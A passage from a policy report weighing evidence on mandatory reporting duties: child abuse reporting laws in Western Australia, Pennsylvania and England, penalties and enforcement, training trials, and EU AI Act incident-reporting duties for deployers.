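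The scope and wording of the two duties probably explain part of the difference between Western Australia's results and Pennsylvania's. Sexual abuse is hard to detect, but reporters agree on what it is. Neglect can be hard to distinguish from poverty, so an untrained neighbour who must report it has much more room for error than a nurse who must report sexual abuse. Western Australia also required a belief on reasonable grounds, which sounds more demanding than Pennsylvania's "reasonable suspicion".

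Preparation also differed. Pennsylvania's legislature added no money to handle the expected reports, despite warnings from county officials. The state estimated that four in ten callers gave up waiting on the hotline in early 2015. An audit cited by the Center for Health Journalism found that 22 per cent of calls, or 41,990, went unanswered in all of 2015. Some of those calls may have been about real cases.

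A first reporting duty for AI deployers would start from almost nothing, as Western Australia's did. That is a reason to expect that a narrow first version would find real cases, but not that each later extension would. Software that monitors millions of users could also produce enough false alarms to cancel out the gain much sooner.

### What the extra reports cost

**Families suffer the most obvious harm.** Caseworkers question parents and children and may look through closets and pantries. David Oh, a Philadelphia city councillor, took his son to hospital after the boy broke his collarbone in martial arts practice. The hospital's social worker said she had no choice but to report Oh, and the city later found the report unfounded. Lisa Mothee, also from Philadelphia, lost all five of her children for eight months after a hospital reported that her newborn had tested positive for opioids.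 A lawyer for the city's agency had told the court that the agency had no reason to believe the children were in danger.

Families who hear such stories may avoid doctors and schools. The sociologist Kelley Fong, whose research ProPublica describes, interviewed dozens of poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, and some avoided public assistance because they feared being reported. Interviews like these can't show how many families stay away, and neither can an agency's statistics, because a family that avoids a clinic leaves no record there.

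Neglect is easy to confuse with poverty. According to Child Trends, 76 per cent of substantiated reports include an allegation of neglect, and every state's definition of maltreatment includes at least one factor related to income. A family in a damp, overcrowded flat may need a lawyer to deal with the landlord more than it needs an investigator.

**Reports and investigations fall unequally by race.** More than half of Black children in the United States go through an investigation before they turn 18, compared with about a quarter of white children, according to Children's Rights. In Philadelphia, Black children make up about 42 per cent of children but about 66 per cent of those reported. Poverty accounts for some of this, so the gap alone doesn't measure prejudice. But the physician and historian Mical Raz, in *Preventing Child Abuse*, writes that clinicians report too many poor and minority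 families and too few white and privileged ones. If so, a stronger duty could add unnecessary reports about families already reported too often, while still missing abuse in the others.

**Investigators lose time they need for serious cases.** Between 2015 and 2019, Pennsylvania's caseworkers dismissed the cases of 24 out of every 25 children referred for investigation by education staff. The number of children in the state who died or nearly died from abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021. Rachel Berger, a paediatrician who served on the task force behind the reform, told legislators that it "may have inadvertently made children less safe". State officials attribute the rise to more careful recording of severe cases and to the fentanyl epidemic, and the data don't show who is right. A company that reviews chatbot alerts could also lose time it needs for serious cases, even if the number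 of real emergencies stayed the same.

### Abolish, narrow or keep

The psychologist Gary Melton called mandatory reporting "a policy without reason" in 2005. The best argument for abolishing it is that the duty makes professionals worse at their jobs. A doctor who could have helped a mother get treatment must report her, and the threat of punishment encourages professionals to report to protect themselves. After sixty years, nobody has shown that the reports make children safer. Everyone would still be free to report without the duty. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, says abolition would let professionals use their own judgement about when to call.

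Other critics would keep the duty but narrow it. Besharov and Laumann want statutes to name specific parental behaviour and conditions linked to severe harm. They would not accept a child's behaviour, such as unusual shyness, as sufficient grounds for a report. The Regulatory Review's *Shifting Mandated Reporting Laws From Family Surveillance to Assistance* (2021) describes a proposal by Harvey, Gupta-Kagan and Church for schools to keep reporting severe abuse and neglect but direct other struggling families to legal and social help. Philadelphia's child welfare agency has planned a separate phone line for the same purpose.

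"Mandated reporting is still a policy with reason", Mathews and Bross's reply to Melton, defends the duty on empirical and philosophical grounds. Mathews's later research supplies much of the empirical case. Victims of sexual abuse seldom come forward in time. One review cited in the 2020 Australian article found that 60 to 70 per cent of adult survivors had told nobody during childhood. The youngest victims of physical abuse can't tell anyone. These children depend on an adult who notices, and some adults, like the officials at Penn State, have strong reasons to keep quiet. Restoring professional judgement, as Wexler wants, would leave the decision to report with such people too.

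Defenders also argue that the duty need not overwhelm the agencies. In Victoria, reports of sexual abuse rose for two years after the duty began and then stayed level for twelve. In Western Australia's peak year, one child in 156 was the subject of a sexual abuse report, equivalent to two or three pupils in a school of 400. The 2020 article calls this sustainable. On this view, overloaded investigators need more money and better screening, because scrapping the duty would reduce their caseload partly by leaving abused children undetected again.

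This reply is strong for sexual abuse but much weaker for everything else. Sexual abuse makes up only about 10 to 12 per cent of Australian maltreatment reports, and the claim of sustainability is based on the number of reports, not the cost of investigating them. In *Can reliance be placed on a report used by academics and others*, even Mandate Now, which campaigns for a reporting duty in Britain, agrees with much of what Melton says, though it objects that his argument doesn't apply to sexual abuse. The evidence supports a narrow duty better than it supports either abolition or a duty to report every kind of harm.

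Both sides lack the most important evidence. None of these studies observed a repeal, so the case for abolition rests on a guess about what professionals would do without the legal threat. The studies also didn't follow children to see whether a report improved their lives, a question that Tonmyr and colleagues call unanswered. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a review mapping five decades of research, starts by questioning whether any causal evidence exists even on how the laws affect reporting.

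The WA Government's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in WA* lists psychologists, school counsellors and youth justice workers among those who must now report in Western Australia. The state added these groups in stages up to 2025 so that it could train them first. Staging also lets a government measure how many more real cases each group uncovers before adding the next. Legislators could phase in a duty for schools, employers and platforms that use AI in the same way.

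## Do penalties improve reporting?

Nobody has shown that penalties improve reporting. A recent comparison of American states found no link between the penalty for failing to report and how much people report, but it could easily have missed one. Prosecutors charge so few people that the study was mostly comparing unenforced penalties.

### Comparing states

*Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation* (Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues, 2025) matched national data on child abuse reports with a database of state policies. It tested whether states that punish failure to report, or punish it more severely, had higher report rates or reports that investigators were more likely to substantiate. It found no direct relationship between penalties and either outcome.

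This is weak evidence that penalties have no effect, partly because nearly all states punish failure to report. A comparison of states with and without a penalty therefore depends on the one or two states without one. Severity varies more, but a nurse who has never heard of anyone being charged may not know or care whether the maximum sentence is 30 days or five years.

The study, which Rosenberg and colleagues presented as a conference abstract, adjusted for each child's race or ethnicity, age and earlier maltreatment. It didn't adjust for differences between the states themselves, such as poverty or the staffing of child protection agencies. Legislators may also raise penalties because reporting has failed, as Pennsylvania's did after the Sandusky scandal. If states with poor reporting choose harsher penalties, those penalties could improve reporting and still appear useless when compared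 with states where reporting was better to begin with.

The outcome measures are also imprecise. According to the same team's earlier brief for Child Trends, the national database covers reports that agencies accepted, so thousands of weak calls prompted by a penalty might not appear in it. Nearly a third of reports come from family and friends, whom most states don't require to report. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so a moderate effect remains possible.

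Following one place over time would be better, but legislatures rarely change only the penalty. Pennsylvania changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the large increase in reports that ProPublica describes came from fear of prosecution.

New South Wales, by contrast, removed its criminal penalty in 2010, according to *Mandatory reporting for England and for Wales* (2022), part of the final report of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA). The same reform raised the state's reporting threshold, which again makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, reporting there did not depend on the criminal law. Nearly all the Sydney nurses in Mawhinney and Fraser's survey five years later had made reports, though some of those reports may date from before the change.

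Confirmed cases of sexual abuse doubled in Western Australia after the reporting duty began, and the penalty there for failing to report is only a $6,000 fine. In France, the penalty is up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine if the child is under 15. Ireland has no criminal penalty. Nobody has compared results across these jurisdictions in a way that isolates the effect of the penalty.

### How rarely prosecutors act

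Pennsylvania publishes unusually good figures on prosecutions for failure to report, which is an offence there ranging from a second-degree misdemeanour to a third-degree felony. The Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts' *Mandated Reporters Charged with Failure to Report Data in Pennsylvania* (2025) counts 51 cases filed from 2020 to 2024, or about ten a year, with a range of 4 to 15. It lists 16 cases from Westmoreland and Lackawanna counties and none from Philadelphia. The number of convictions may be lower.

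Nobody knows how many mandated reporters unlawfully stayed silent, so the chance of punishment cannot be calculated from ten cases a year. If there were 10,000 such failures a year, the chance of a charge would be one in a thousand.

### A simple decision rule

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty.

Suppose a teacher thinks there is a probability *p* that a child is being harmed. Reporting costs her *k* in time and trouble, plus *w* if the report turns out to be wrong, perhaps because she has upset a family for nothing. Her expected cost of reporting is therefore *k* + (1 − *p*)*w*. If she stays silent and the harm is real, she bears a moral cost *H*, and with probability *q* she also receives a sanction *S*. Her expected cost of silence is *p*(*H* + *qS*). She reports when silence would cost her more, which after rearranging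 means when

*p* > (*k* + *w*) ÷ (*H* + *qS* + *w*)

With *k* = 1, *w* = 2 and *H* = 4, the results are as follows.

| Penalty | Chance of punishment (*q*) | Sanction (*S*) | She reports if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moderate, sometimes enforced | 0.1 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Severe, sometimes enforced | 0.1 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Severe, hardly ever enforced | 0.001 | 100 | 0.49 |

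A severe penalty has almost no effect if prosecutors hardly ever use it. A penalty one-tenth as severe does more if one in ten people who fail to report receives it. Raising the maximum sentence therefore changes very little for people who judge the risk correctly, unless the legislature also gives prosecutors a reason or the means to bring cases. People who overestimate the risk may still report out of fear.

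The severe penalty does increase reporting when prosecutors enforce it. Under the moderate penalty, the teacher reports only cases where she puts the probability of harm above 43 per cent; under the severe one, she also reports those between 19 and 43 per cent. More abused children are identified, but a smaller share of her reports are real cases. Whether this counts as over-reporting depends on the legal threshold. If "reasonable suspicion" means roughly a one-in-five chance, the law already required her to report nearly all of these additional cases.

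Under this rule, a poor response from the authorities can also cancel out a penalty. Suppose she comes to believe the agency will do little, so keeping quiet troubles her less and *H* falls from 4 to 2. Under the moderate penalty, she then reports only when *p* exceeds 0.60. The legislature would have to triple the sanction to bring her threshold back to 0.43, and hiring more caseworkers might be a better option.

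Real reporters don't calculate like this. Also, *p* is fixed in the model, but a person who fears punishment for what she knows may avoid questioning the child.

### Banks that cry wolf

Penalties strong enough to change behaviour can cause problems, as banking shows. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and regulators can fine them heavily if they don't. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens as the fines rise.

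In the model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions look odd, but it can't be certain that any of them is laundering. The government has too few investigators to examine every transaction, so it relies on the bank to pick out the suspicious ones. If unreported laundering later comes to light, the government fines the bank, and the bank can't prove how innocent the transaction looked at the time. Higher fines therefore push the bank to report weaker suspicions. At the extreme, it reports every transaction, and investigators know no more than if it had reported none.

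The teacher's rule treats each report separately, so it leaves out the effect that Takáts includes, that each report makes all the others harder to find. Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to be selective.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, but it is disputed how many of these anyone uses. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Among the banks that kept records, the median had heard back from law enforcement on 4 per cent of its reports. The banks have an interest in a low figure, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the share that proves useful may be much higher.

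An AI company that monitors its users with software is more like a bank than a teacher. Once the software exists, sending another report takes almost no effort, and the user bears most of the harm if it is wrong. If *k* = 0.1, *w* = 0 and *H* = 1 in the rule, and the company faces the severe penalty with a one-in-ten chance of punishment, it reports anyone who has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A fee that brought *k* to 1 would raise the threshold to 9 per cent. These figures are again invented, but the direction is clear. A fine that might barely change what a teacher does could make a platform report almost everyone its software flags. Fines on platforms that fail to report child abuse images create a similar incentive.

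### England's choice: punish obstruction, not silence

England has deliberately avoided criminalising failure to report. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires adults who work or volunteer with children in certain roles, such as teachers, health workers and sports coaches, to report suspected child sex offences to the police or the local authority.

The duty is narrow. It begins only if the adult

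- witnesses the abuse,
- hears something from a child that would make a reasonable person in the same role suspect it,
- hears something from a person that suggests that this person committed it,
- sees an image or hears a recording that appears to capture it, or
- sees an image that may be illegal to possess.

A teacher who notices that a pupil has become withdrawn has no duty to report this under the act, though under existing official guidance she should still pass on her concern. The act also makes exceptions for some consensual activity between teenagers, and lets a reporter wait up to seven days if reporting sooner would endanger the child. Nobody has to repeat a report that a colleague has made.

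An adult who breaks the duty commits no crime, but the Disclosure and Barring Service may consider adding them to its list of people banned from working with children. Professional regulators can also review whether a doctor or teacher is fit to practise.

The prison sentence applies to people who obstruct a report, rather than those who fail to make one. Anyone who knows that a person has a duty to report, and does anything intended to prevent or deter them from doing so, can receive up to seven years. A head teacher would commit this offence by threatening to sack a member of staff for calling the police and, it seems, by falsely claiming to have already made the report. A person has a defence if they argued only about when to report, and did so in the child's interests.

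The decision rule shows why this might be a sensible target. Suppose the teacher expects her manager to punish her for reporting, and this adds 3 to *k*. Under the moderate penalty, the probability at which she reports rises from 0.43 to 0.86, so she waits until she is much surer. A heavier penalty for silence would leave her facing threats from both the law and her manager. An offence of obstruction is meant to remove the manager's threat.

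The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* argues that criminal penalties for failing to report could have a "chilling effect". Millions of people in England work with children in the roles concerned, and many are volunteers, such as parents who help with a sports team. Some might stop if they could be prosecuted for an honest mistake, which would leave fewer adults to notice abuse. The government adds that barring is already a serious consequence, because people can lose their livelihood.

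The Home Office's *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), the official assessment of the duty's likely effects, adds that making it a crime not to report abuse does not adequately address an organisation's responsibility for a cover-up. The law would punish a coach who kept quiet, but perhaps not the club that told him to.

IICSA recommended making it a crime to fail to report abuse after witnessing it or hearing of it from a child or the abuser. The inquiry argued that anyone who does this has deliberately withheld information from the people who could protect the child. It called this "inexcusable" and wanted a sanction that reflected how serious it was.

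The inquiry's proposal answers much of the government's worry about honest mistakes. The inquiry also wanted adults to report recognised signs of abuse, but it proposed no criminal penalty for missing them because signs are harder to interpret. IICSA's *The case for mandatory reporting* (2022) notes that other countries also tend to reserve criminal penalties for abuse that the reporter knew about, or for a narrow group of professionals. The government limited the duty to roughly the cases in which the inquiry wanted failure to report to be a crime, then removed the criminal penalty. Volunteers might still misunderstand the law and be frightened off, but neither side has produced evidence of how many would be.

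The government also made inconsistent statements about penalties. Community Care's *No criminal sanction for failing to report child sexual abuse*, an article in a news outlet for social workers, reports that the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, had promised "professional and criminal sanctions" for failing to report or covering up abuse. When the bill appeared without a criminal offence of failing to report, the policing minister, Diana Johnson, told MPs that the inquiry's recommendations "were not about criminalising those individuals", although the inquiry's text plainly recommends doing so.

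Not every campaigner wanted criminal penalties. Lucy Duckworth of The Survivors Trust, which represents specialist support services for victims of rape and sexual abuse, told Community Care that they wouldn't work because "people wouldn't believe it would happen". She thinks people fear for their reputations and jobs. She prefers a smaller sanction that people believe will be imposed over a larger one they doubt.

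But barring may be unlikely too. Jonathan West, a director of Mandate Now, objected in a comment beneath the article that barring depends on a referral to the barring service, usually from the employer after it has dismissed the silent person or moved them to other work. An organisation that cares most about its reputation has little reason to dismiss an employee who protected it. A professional regulator may hear of the case another way, but a volunteer coach has no such regulator. West's objection is a good one and applies to any duty that relies on an organisation to punish its own staff for silence.

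### What the duty may cost and find

The Home Office estimates that the duty will cost between £25 million and £137 million over ten years, with a central figure of about £77 million. It describes police work as the largest cost, but its summary table lists police costs as zero. The other items in the table add up to only about £26 million in the central case, so the zero is probably a mistake.

These totals exclude social care, which could cost more than everything else combined. The Home Office's separate central estimate is £78 million for 90 more children in care, and its high estimate is £469 million.

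Officials expect England's new reporting duty to lead the police to record about 310 more offences a year, an increase of 0.3 per cent, and about 25 of these to reach court. They chose the percentage in internal discussions because they considered other countries too different to use as a guide. A small rise is plausible, since many English professionals already have official guidance to report abuse and the new duty covers less than Western Australia's. But reports almost quadrupled in Western Australia, and if England sees a similar rise, the estimate will be far too low.

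The central assumption is that social services would receive 1,500 more referrals a year, of which about 490 would lead to an assessment that identifies sexual abuse. The implied yield from these additional referrals, about one in three, is therefore also an assumption and not a finding.

The Home Office put no monetary value on the benefits, but it calculated that the duty would cover its costs, excluding social care costs, if it prevented about 775 offences over ten years. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), an independent body that reviews government impact assessments, found the first version of the Home Office's assessment not fit for purpose because it contained too little evidence. The committee passed a revised version but rated its analysis of costs and benefits weak.

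The Home Office expects the obstruction offence to lead to at most one prosecution every two years, based on the record of similar crimes. Police recorded an average of 17 cases a year of one such crime, failing to disclose suspected money laundering. The threat of seven years in prison may therefore deter managers no better than Pennsylvania's penalties deter teachers from staying silent. The offence could still help by letting an employee tell a manager that interfering is a crime, but only if employees know about it.

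The act's timetable leaves time for training. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), a notice from the NSPCC, a British children's charity. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in *Offences against Children* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the duty would begin at least 12 months later.

A review is due five years after the duty begins, so in 2032 at the earliest. It may reveal little about penalties. The Home Office admits that the police don't routinely record how a case reached them, and that linking any change to the duty would be "fundamentally challenging, if not impossible". England has until at least April 2027 to start recording who made each report. Those records would at least show whether the people under the new duty had begun to report more.

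## Do training and support improve reporting?

Training teaches people what a reporting duty requires, and they remember part of it for at least a few months. Researchers don't know whether trainees then report more of the right cases, because studies have mostly tested their knowledge and attitudes and hardly ever looked at their reports. There is even less evidence for advice lines, decision guides and other help for people facing a real case.

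### What the trials found

The fullest account is *Child protection training for professionals to improve reporting of child abuse* (2022), a review by Walsh, Eggins and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses health care research. They searched for controlled studies up to June 2021 and found 11 trials that met their criteria, with 1,484 participants in total. Nine trials took place in the United States, one in Canada and one in the Netherlands. Six tested courses for teachers, and none included police officers. The courses ranged from a single two-hour workshop to six 90-minute seminars.

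Because the trials used different scales, the reviewers converted the results into standardised mean differences. Each is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. In a 1988 trial, for example, trained teachers averaged 35.7 points on a set of invented cases and untrained teachers averaged 25.2. The standard deviation was about 6.6 points, so the 10.5-point gap is a standardised mean difference of about 1.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

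| Outcome | People | Standardised mean difference (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases reported, by the person's own account | 42 | 0.81 (0.18 to 1.43) | Very low |
| Responses to invented cases | 87 | 1.81 (1.30 to 2.32) | Very low |
| Knowledge of the reporting duty | 744 | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.21) | Low |
| Knowledge of abuse and neglect in general | 154 | 0.68 (0.35 to 1.01) | Very low |
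| Knowledge of sexual abuse | 238 | 1.44 (0.43 to 2.45) | Very low |
| Skill in telling reportable cases from others | 25 | 0.94 (0.11 to 1.77) | Very low |
| Attitudes to the duty | 741 | 0.61 (0.47 to 0.76) | Very low |

These effects look large. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations means the average trained person knows more about the duty than roughly 86 per cent of untrained people.

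The result for real cases is much less certain because it comes from one 1994 trial, in which 42 teachers said whether they had reported anyone in the three months after the course. Nobody in the untrained group had. With groups of 21, five or six trained teachers making one report each would be enough to produce an effect of about 0.81.

The result for invented cases comes from that trial and the 1988 one. Both concerned sexual abuse, and the score covered recognising signs and responding to a child's disclosure as well as reporting. The teachers also answered right after a course that had taught them what to do, which is very different from facing a parent they know.

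Cochrane reviewers initially rate evidence from randomised trials as high certainty, then lower the rating for faults. Walsh and colleagues lowered it for every outcome for risk of bias, because participants knew whether they had taken the course, most measures relied on participants' own answers, and several trials lost participants or left out results. They also lowered it for every outcome for indirectness, because the outcome either came from a single study or was only a stand-in for reporting. They lowered most outcomes a further level because the samples were small. A "low" rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, and "very low" means that it probably does.

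Only one trial used assessors who didn't know which participants had taken the course. Experienced paediatricians watched recordings of Dutch emergency nurses handling simulated cases, and scored the questions they asked and the checklists they filled in. The trained nurses did better, but about a third of the original 38 had dropped out.

### More reports or better ones

None of the 11 trials used official records of reports, assessed the quality of reports or measured adverse effects such as over-reporting. This is a serious gap because a course can make people more willing to report anything that worries them, or better at telling which worries are justified.

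In an invented example, school staff have concerns about 1,000 children, of whom 100 are victims of abuse.

| | Abused children reported | Other children reported | Total reports | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| After a course that makes staff keener | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| After a course that improves their judgement | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

Both courses bring 20 more abused children to the agency's attention. But if a trial only counted reports, the first course would appear to double reporting and the second would appear to have no effect.

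Researchers can tell the two effects apart by including cases that don't call for a report. A 2010 trial with mental health professionals included one reportable and one non-reportable case for each of four kinds of maltreatment. Walsh and colleagues couldn't use the results because they combined data from students and qualified staff.

The reviewers doubt that a trial could ever use official records, because agencies' data are unlikely to show whether a reporter took a particular course. They suggest following a whole profession's reports over time instead. A regulator still designing its AI incident form could avoid the problem by asking reporters which training they have had.

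### The iLookOut course

The knowledge and attitude results for more than 700 people both come from one trial of an online course called iLookOut. Mathews, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested the course on childcare workers in Pennsylvania and reported the results in *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*. American childcare workers look after more than seven million young children but make less than 1 per cent of reports to child protection agencies.

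The learner plays a teacher of four-year-olds in scenes filmed from the teacher's point of view, with actors as the children, parents and colleagues. After some scenes the learner must decide what to do, and the course then explains the relevant signs of abuse or points of law. Learners can also open files on the children and on warning signs. The designers wanted learners to feel responsible for taking action as well as know the rules.

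In the summer of 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 762 workers to two groups. One group took a test before and after the course, and the other took the test twice before starting it. Among the 741 who finished, average knowledge scores rose from 13.5 to 16.2 out of 21 in the first group and stayed at about 13.5 in the second. Attitude scores rose from 5.8 to 6.4 on a seven-point scale in the first group and by less than 0.2 in the second. One of the largest changes was in workers' agreement that they must report even if a supervisor disagrees, which is encouraging because supervisors can easily stop reports.

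Earlier training seems to have left many gaps. About 79 per cent of participants had already received some training on child abuse, but on average they got roughly a third of the questions wrong at the start.

iLookOut left gaps too, and these could lead to over-reporting. Many participants still believed that they had to report any injury caused by a parent, any bruise on a child under five and any child who had witnessed domestic violence. Only 20 per cent answered the question on domestic violence correctly after the course, up from 7 per cent before it. Someone who holds these beliefs and has just become more committed to reporting will probably make more unnecessary reports. The researchers recorded no adverse effects, but they didn't look at what participants went on to report.

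Four months later, the researchers retested 201 people who had taken the course. Their average knowledge score had fallen from 16.9 to 15.2, which was still above the whole group's average before the course. On one question, apparently about where to send a report, correct answers fell from 44 to 1 per cent, perhaps because Pennsylvania was changing that rule at about the same time. The 201 were volunteers who had scored better than average after the course, and no untrained group was left to compare them with. The researchers had designed the course themselves, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

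A later trial in Maine used a tougher comparison. *A randomized control trial of a child abuse mandated reporter training* (2021) compared iLookOut with a standard online course, using complete results from 1,094 childcare workers. Knowledge improved by 1.09 standard deviations with iLookOut and 0.67 with the standard course. Attitudes improved by 0.67 with iLookOut and 0.54 with the standard course. The standard course therefore produced about three-fifths of iLookOut's gain in knowledge and four-fifths of its gain in attitudes.

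The Maine researchers also planned to study actual reports. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, a clinical trial listing site, they would measure how many childcare workers' reports the state confirmed or answered by recommending a social service, what share were "low quality", and how much the state spent responding to those. Another copy, Veeva's *iLook Out for Child Abuse*, lists 2,059 participants in three groups, one of which got no training. The 2021 article covers only knowledge and attitudes. Results on the reports themselves would fill much of the gap that the Cochrane reviewers found.

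Evidence from outside the trials is suggestive at best. *Association of child abuse and neglect training with filing reports of concern*, a national survey of Norwegian public dental staff, found that those who attended training seminars between 2016 and 2018 were more likely to have filed reports in the same years. Those with five or more days of training were the most likely to have filed. But staff who see more maltreated children, or who care more about the subject, may file more reports and also sign up for more seminars.

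### What states teach and require

About twenty US states require training for at least some mandated reporters, and these requirements tend to expand to more groups. California passed a training requirement for school staff in 2014 and one for day care workers in 2015, according to SFSU (2025), a presentation from San Francisco State University. By 2021 the state had added businesses that hire teenagers and organisations that serve young people.

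The courses often lack detail. Baker, LeBlanc and colleagues analysed the content of state-sponsored online courses in the United States in *Training for mandated reporters of child abuse and neglect*. Only about a quarter of the courses gave a definition, warning signs and examples for each type of maltreatment. The courses averaged three suggestions for responding to a child who discloses abuse. Few explained why reports matter, addressed the reasons people hold back, or discussed how reporting affects the reporter.

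These omissions matter because people who don't report usually doubt the evidence or the value of a report, and a course that covers only the statute and the hotline number addresses neither doubt.

States also seldom check what people learn. Only ten state courses tested users before and after the training, according to an opinion article in The Imprint, a child welfare news outlet. The article promotes iLookOut, so it may stress the faults of other courses, but a before-and-after test is a modest requirement.

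A legal requirement for training makes no visible difference. Child Trends found no overall link between training requirements and the likelihood that investigators substantiated a report, and Rosenberg and colleagues, from the same organisation, found no link with report rates. Neither analysis could account for the quality of the courses. A state counts as requiring training whether its course is a set of slides or a two-hour interactive film, and employers in states without a requirement may train their staff anyway.

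The two publications contradict each other on neglect. According to the 2024 brief, investigators in states that require training were more likely to substantiate reports of other maltreatment than reports of neglect alone. The 2025 conference abstract reports that they were less likely to. The brief's conclusion that required training doesn't help people detect neglect depends on its version of this result, so it is best set aside until the team explains the discrepancy.

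### Help with a real case

A teacher who took a training course two years ago may still need someone to ask for advice today. Offering that support is sensible, but the evidence for it is mainly surveys and professional opinion. The Cochrane review considered only training, so it doesn't show whether support improves reporting.

New South Wales provides an online guide in which reporters answer questions about a case. Depending on the answers, the guide recommends reporting, consulting someone or supporting the family without a report. A few of the Sydney nurses in Mawhinney and Fraser's survey followed its advice not to report, but the survey didn't track what happened to the children, so it can't show whether the advice was right.

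A guide makes decisions more consistent, which helps only if its questions are good. A badly worded question could lead thousands of reporters to make the same mistake. Zellman and Bell's worry that written guidelines would raise the threshold for reporting in practice also applies to guides. But a guide can also record the answers, so that someone can later check the cases that nobody reported.

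English schools must appoint a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who advises colleagues and usually handles referrals. Nobody has shown that such leads, or the telephone advice line that Zellman and Bell wanted, produce better reports. A lead inside the organisation knows the child and is easy to reach, but can also become another superior who stops a report. An outside adviser has no stake in the organisation's reputation, which would be especially useful to an employee worried about a failure of the company's own AI product. An advice line also needs enough staff, as Pennsylvania's unanswered hotline calls show.

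Zellman and Bell's call for more feedback to reporters is also still only a recommendation. Feedback could discourage justified reports. If an agency closes a case because it couldn't find the family, a teacher who hears only "unsubstantiated" may not report her next well-founded suspicion. Telling her whether her report met the threshold, and why, would be more useful.

Some agencies now teach mandated reporters to distinguish neglect from poverty, and to help poor families find support without reporting them. Child Trends recommends this approach. New York introduced a new course for mandated reporters in federal fiscal year 2023, and Child Welfare Monitor, a blog critical of such reforms, speculates that changes in training and messaging may have contributed to a very small fall in referrals between 2023 and 2024. Even if they did, the fall could reflect fewer unnecessary reports about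 poor families, fewer reports of real neglect, or both.

The blog post *A fundamental conflict* objects to a Washington, D.C. course that asks reporters to consider, before they respond to a child's disclosure, whether bias is affecting their decision to call the hotline. The criticism of the timing is fair, because a child who describes abuse has given the adult grounds to report, whatever the family's race, and hesitation could be dangerous. The question about bias makes more sense when a teacher wonders whether a dirty coat is a sign of neglect.

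No course can change the legal threshold, so a teacher who reasonably suspects neglect must report it even if the family also needs money. A trial of these courses should therefore include both cases of poverty alone and cases of real neglect. If trained staff reported fewer of both, the course would have made them less willing to report without improving their judgement.

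## What happens when organisations must report failures of the products they use?

Many failures are never reported to the authority. American hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices since 1991, but in 2016 inspectors were still finding hospitals that didn't. The EU AI Act contains a similar duty for deployers of AI systems, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it may not cover most of the chatbots that schools and offices use.

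### What the EU AI Act requires

The act's incident duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as marking exams or choosing between job applicants.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended act, these are

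- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for products on sale. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay and stop using the system, even if no one has been hurt.

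A deployer must report a danger when it has reason to suspect one, but must report an incident only when it has "identified" one, which sounds closer to knowing that it happened. The duty to report dangers is also written for deployers that followed the instructions. A school that ignored them and suspects, but isn't sure, that the system then harmed a pupil could argue that neither duty applies.

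The provider must make its own report to the authority under Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the deadlines.

| Event | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

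The time limit runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, if a school waits ten days before telling the provider, the provider has only five days left to report. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 pass to the deployer.

Suppose a college uses AI software to mark entrance exams, and a lecturer discovers that the software has been marking down applicants from one ethnic minority. The college must tell the software company and the authority. The company must report the incident within 15 days and look for the cause. Because the incident involves discrimination, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

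### Which dates apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of the deployer's duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The amendment did not change Article 73, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so providers seem to have nothing to report under it yet.

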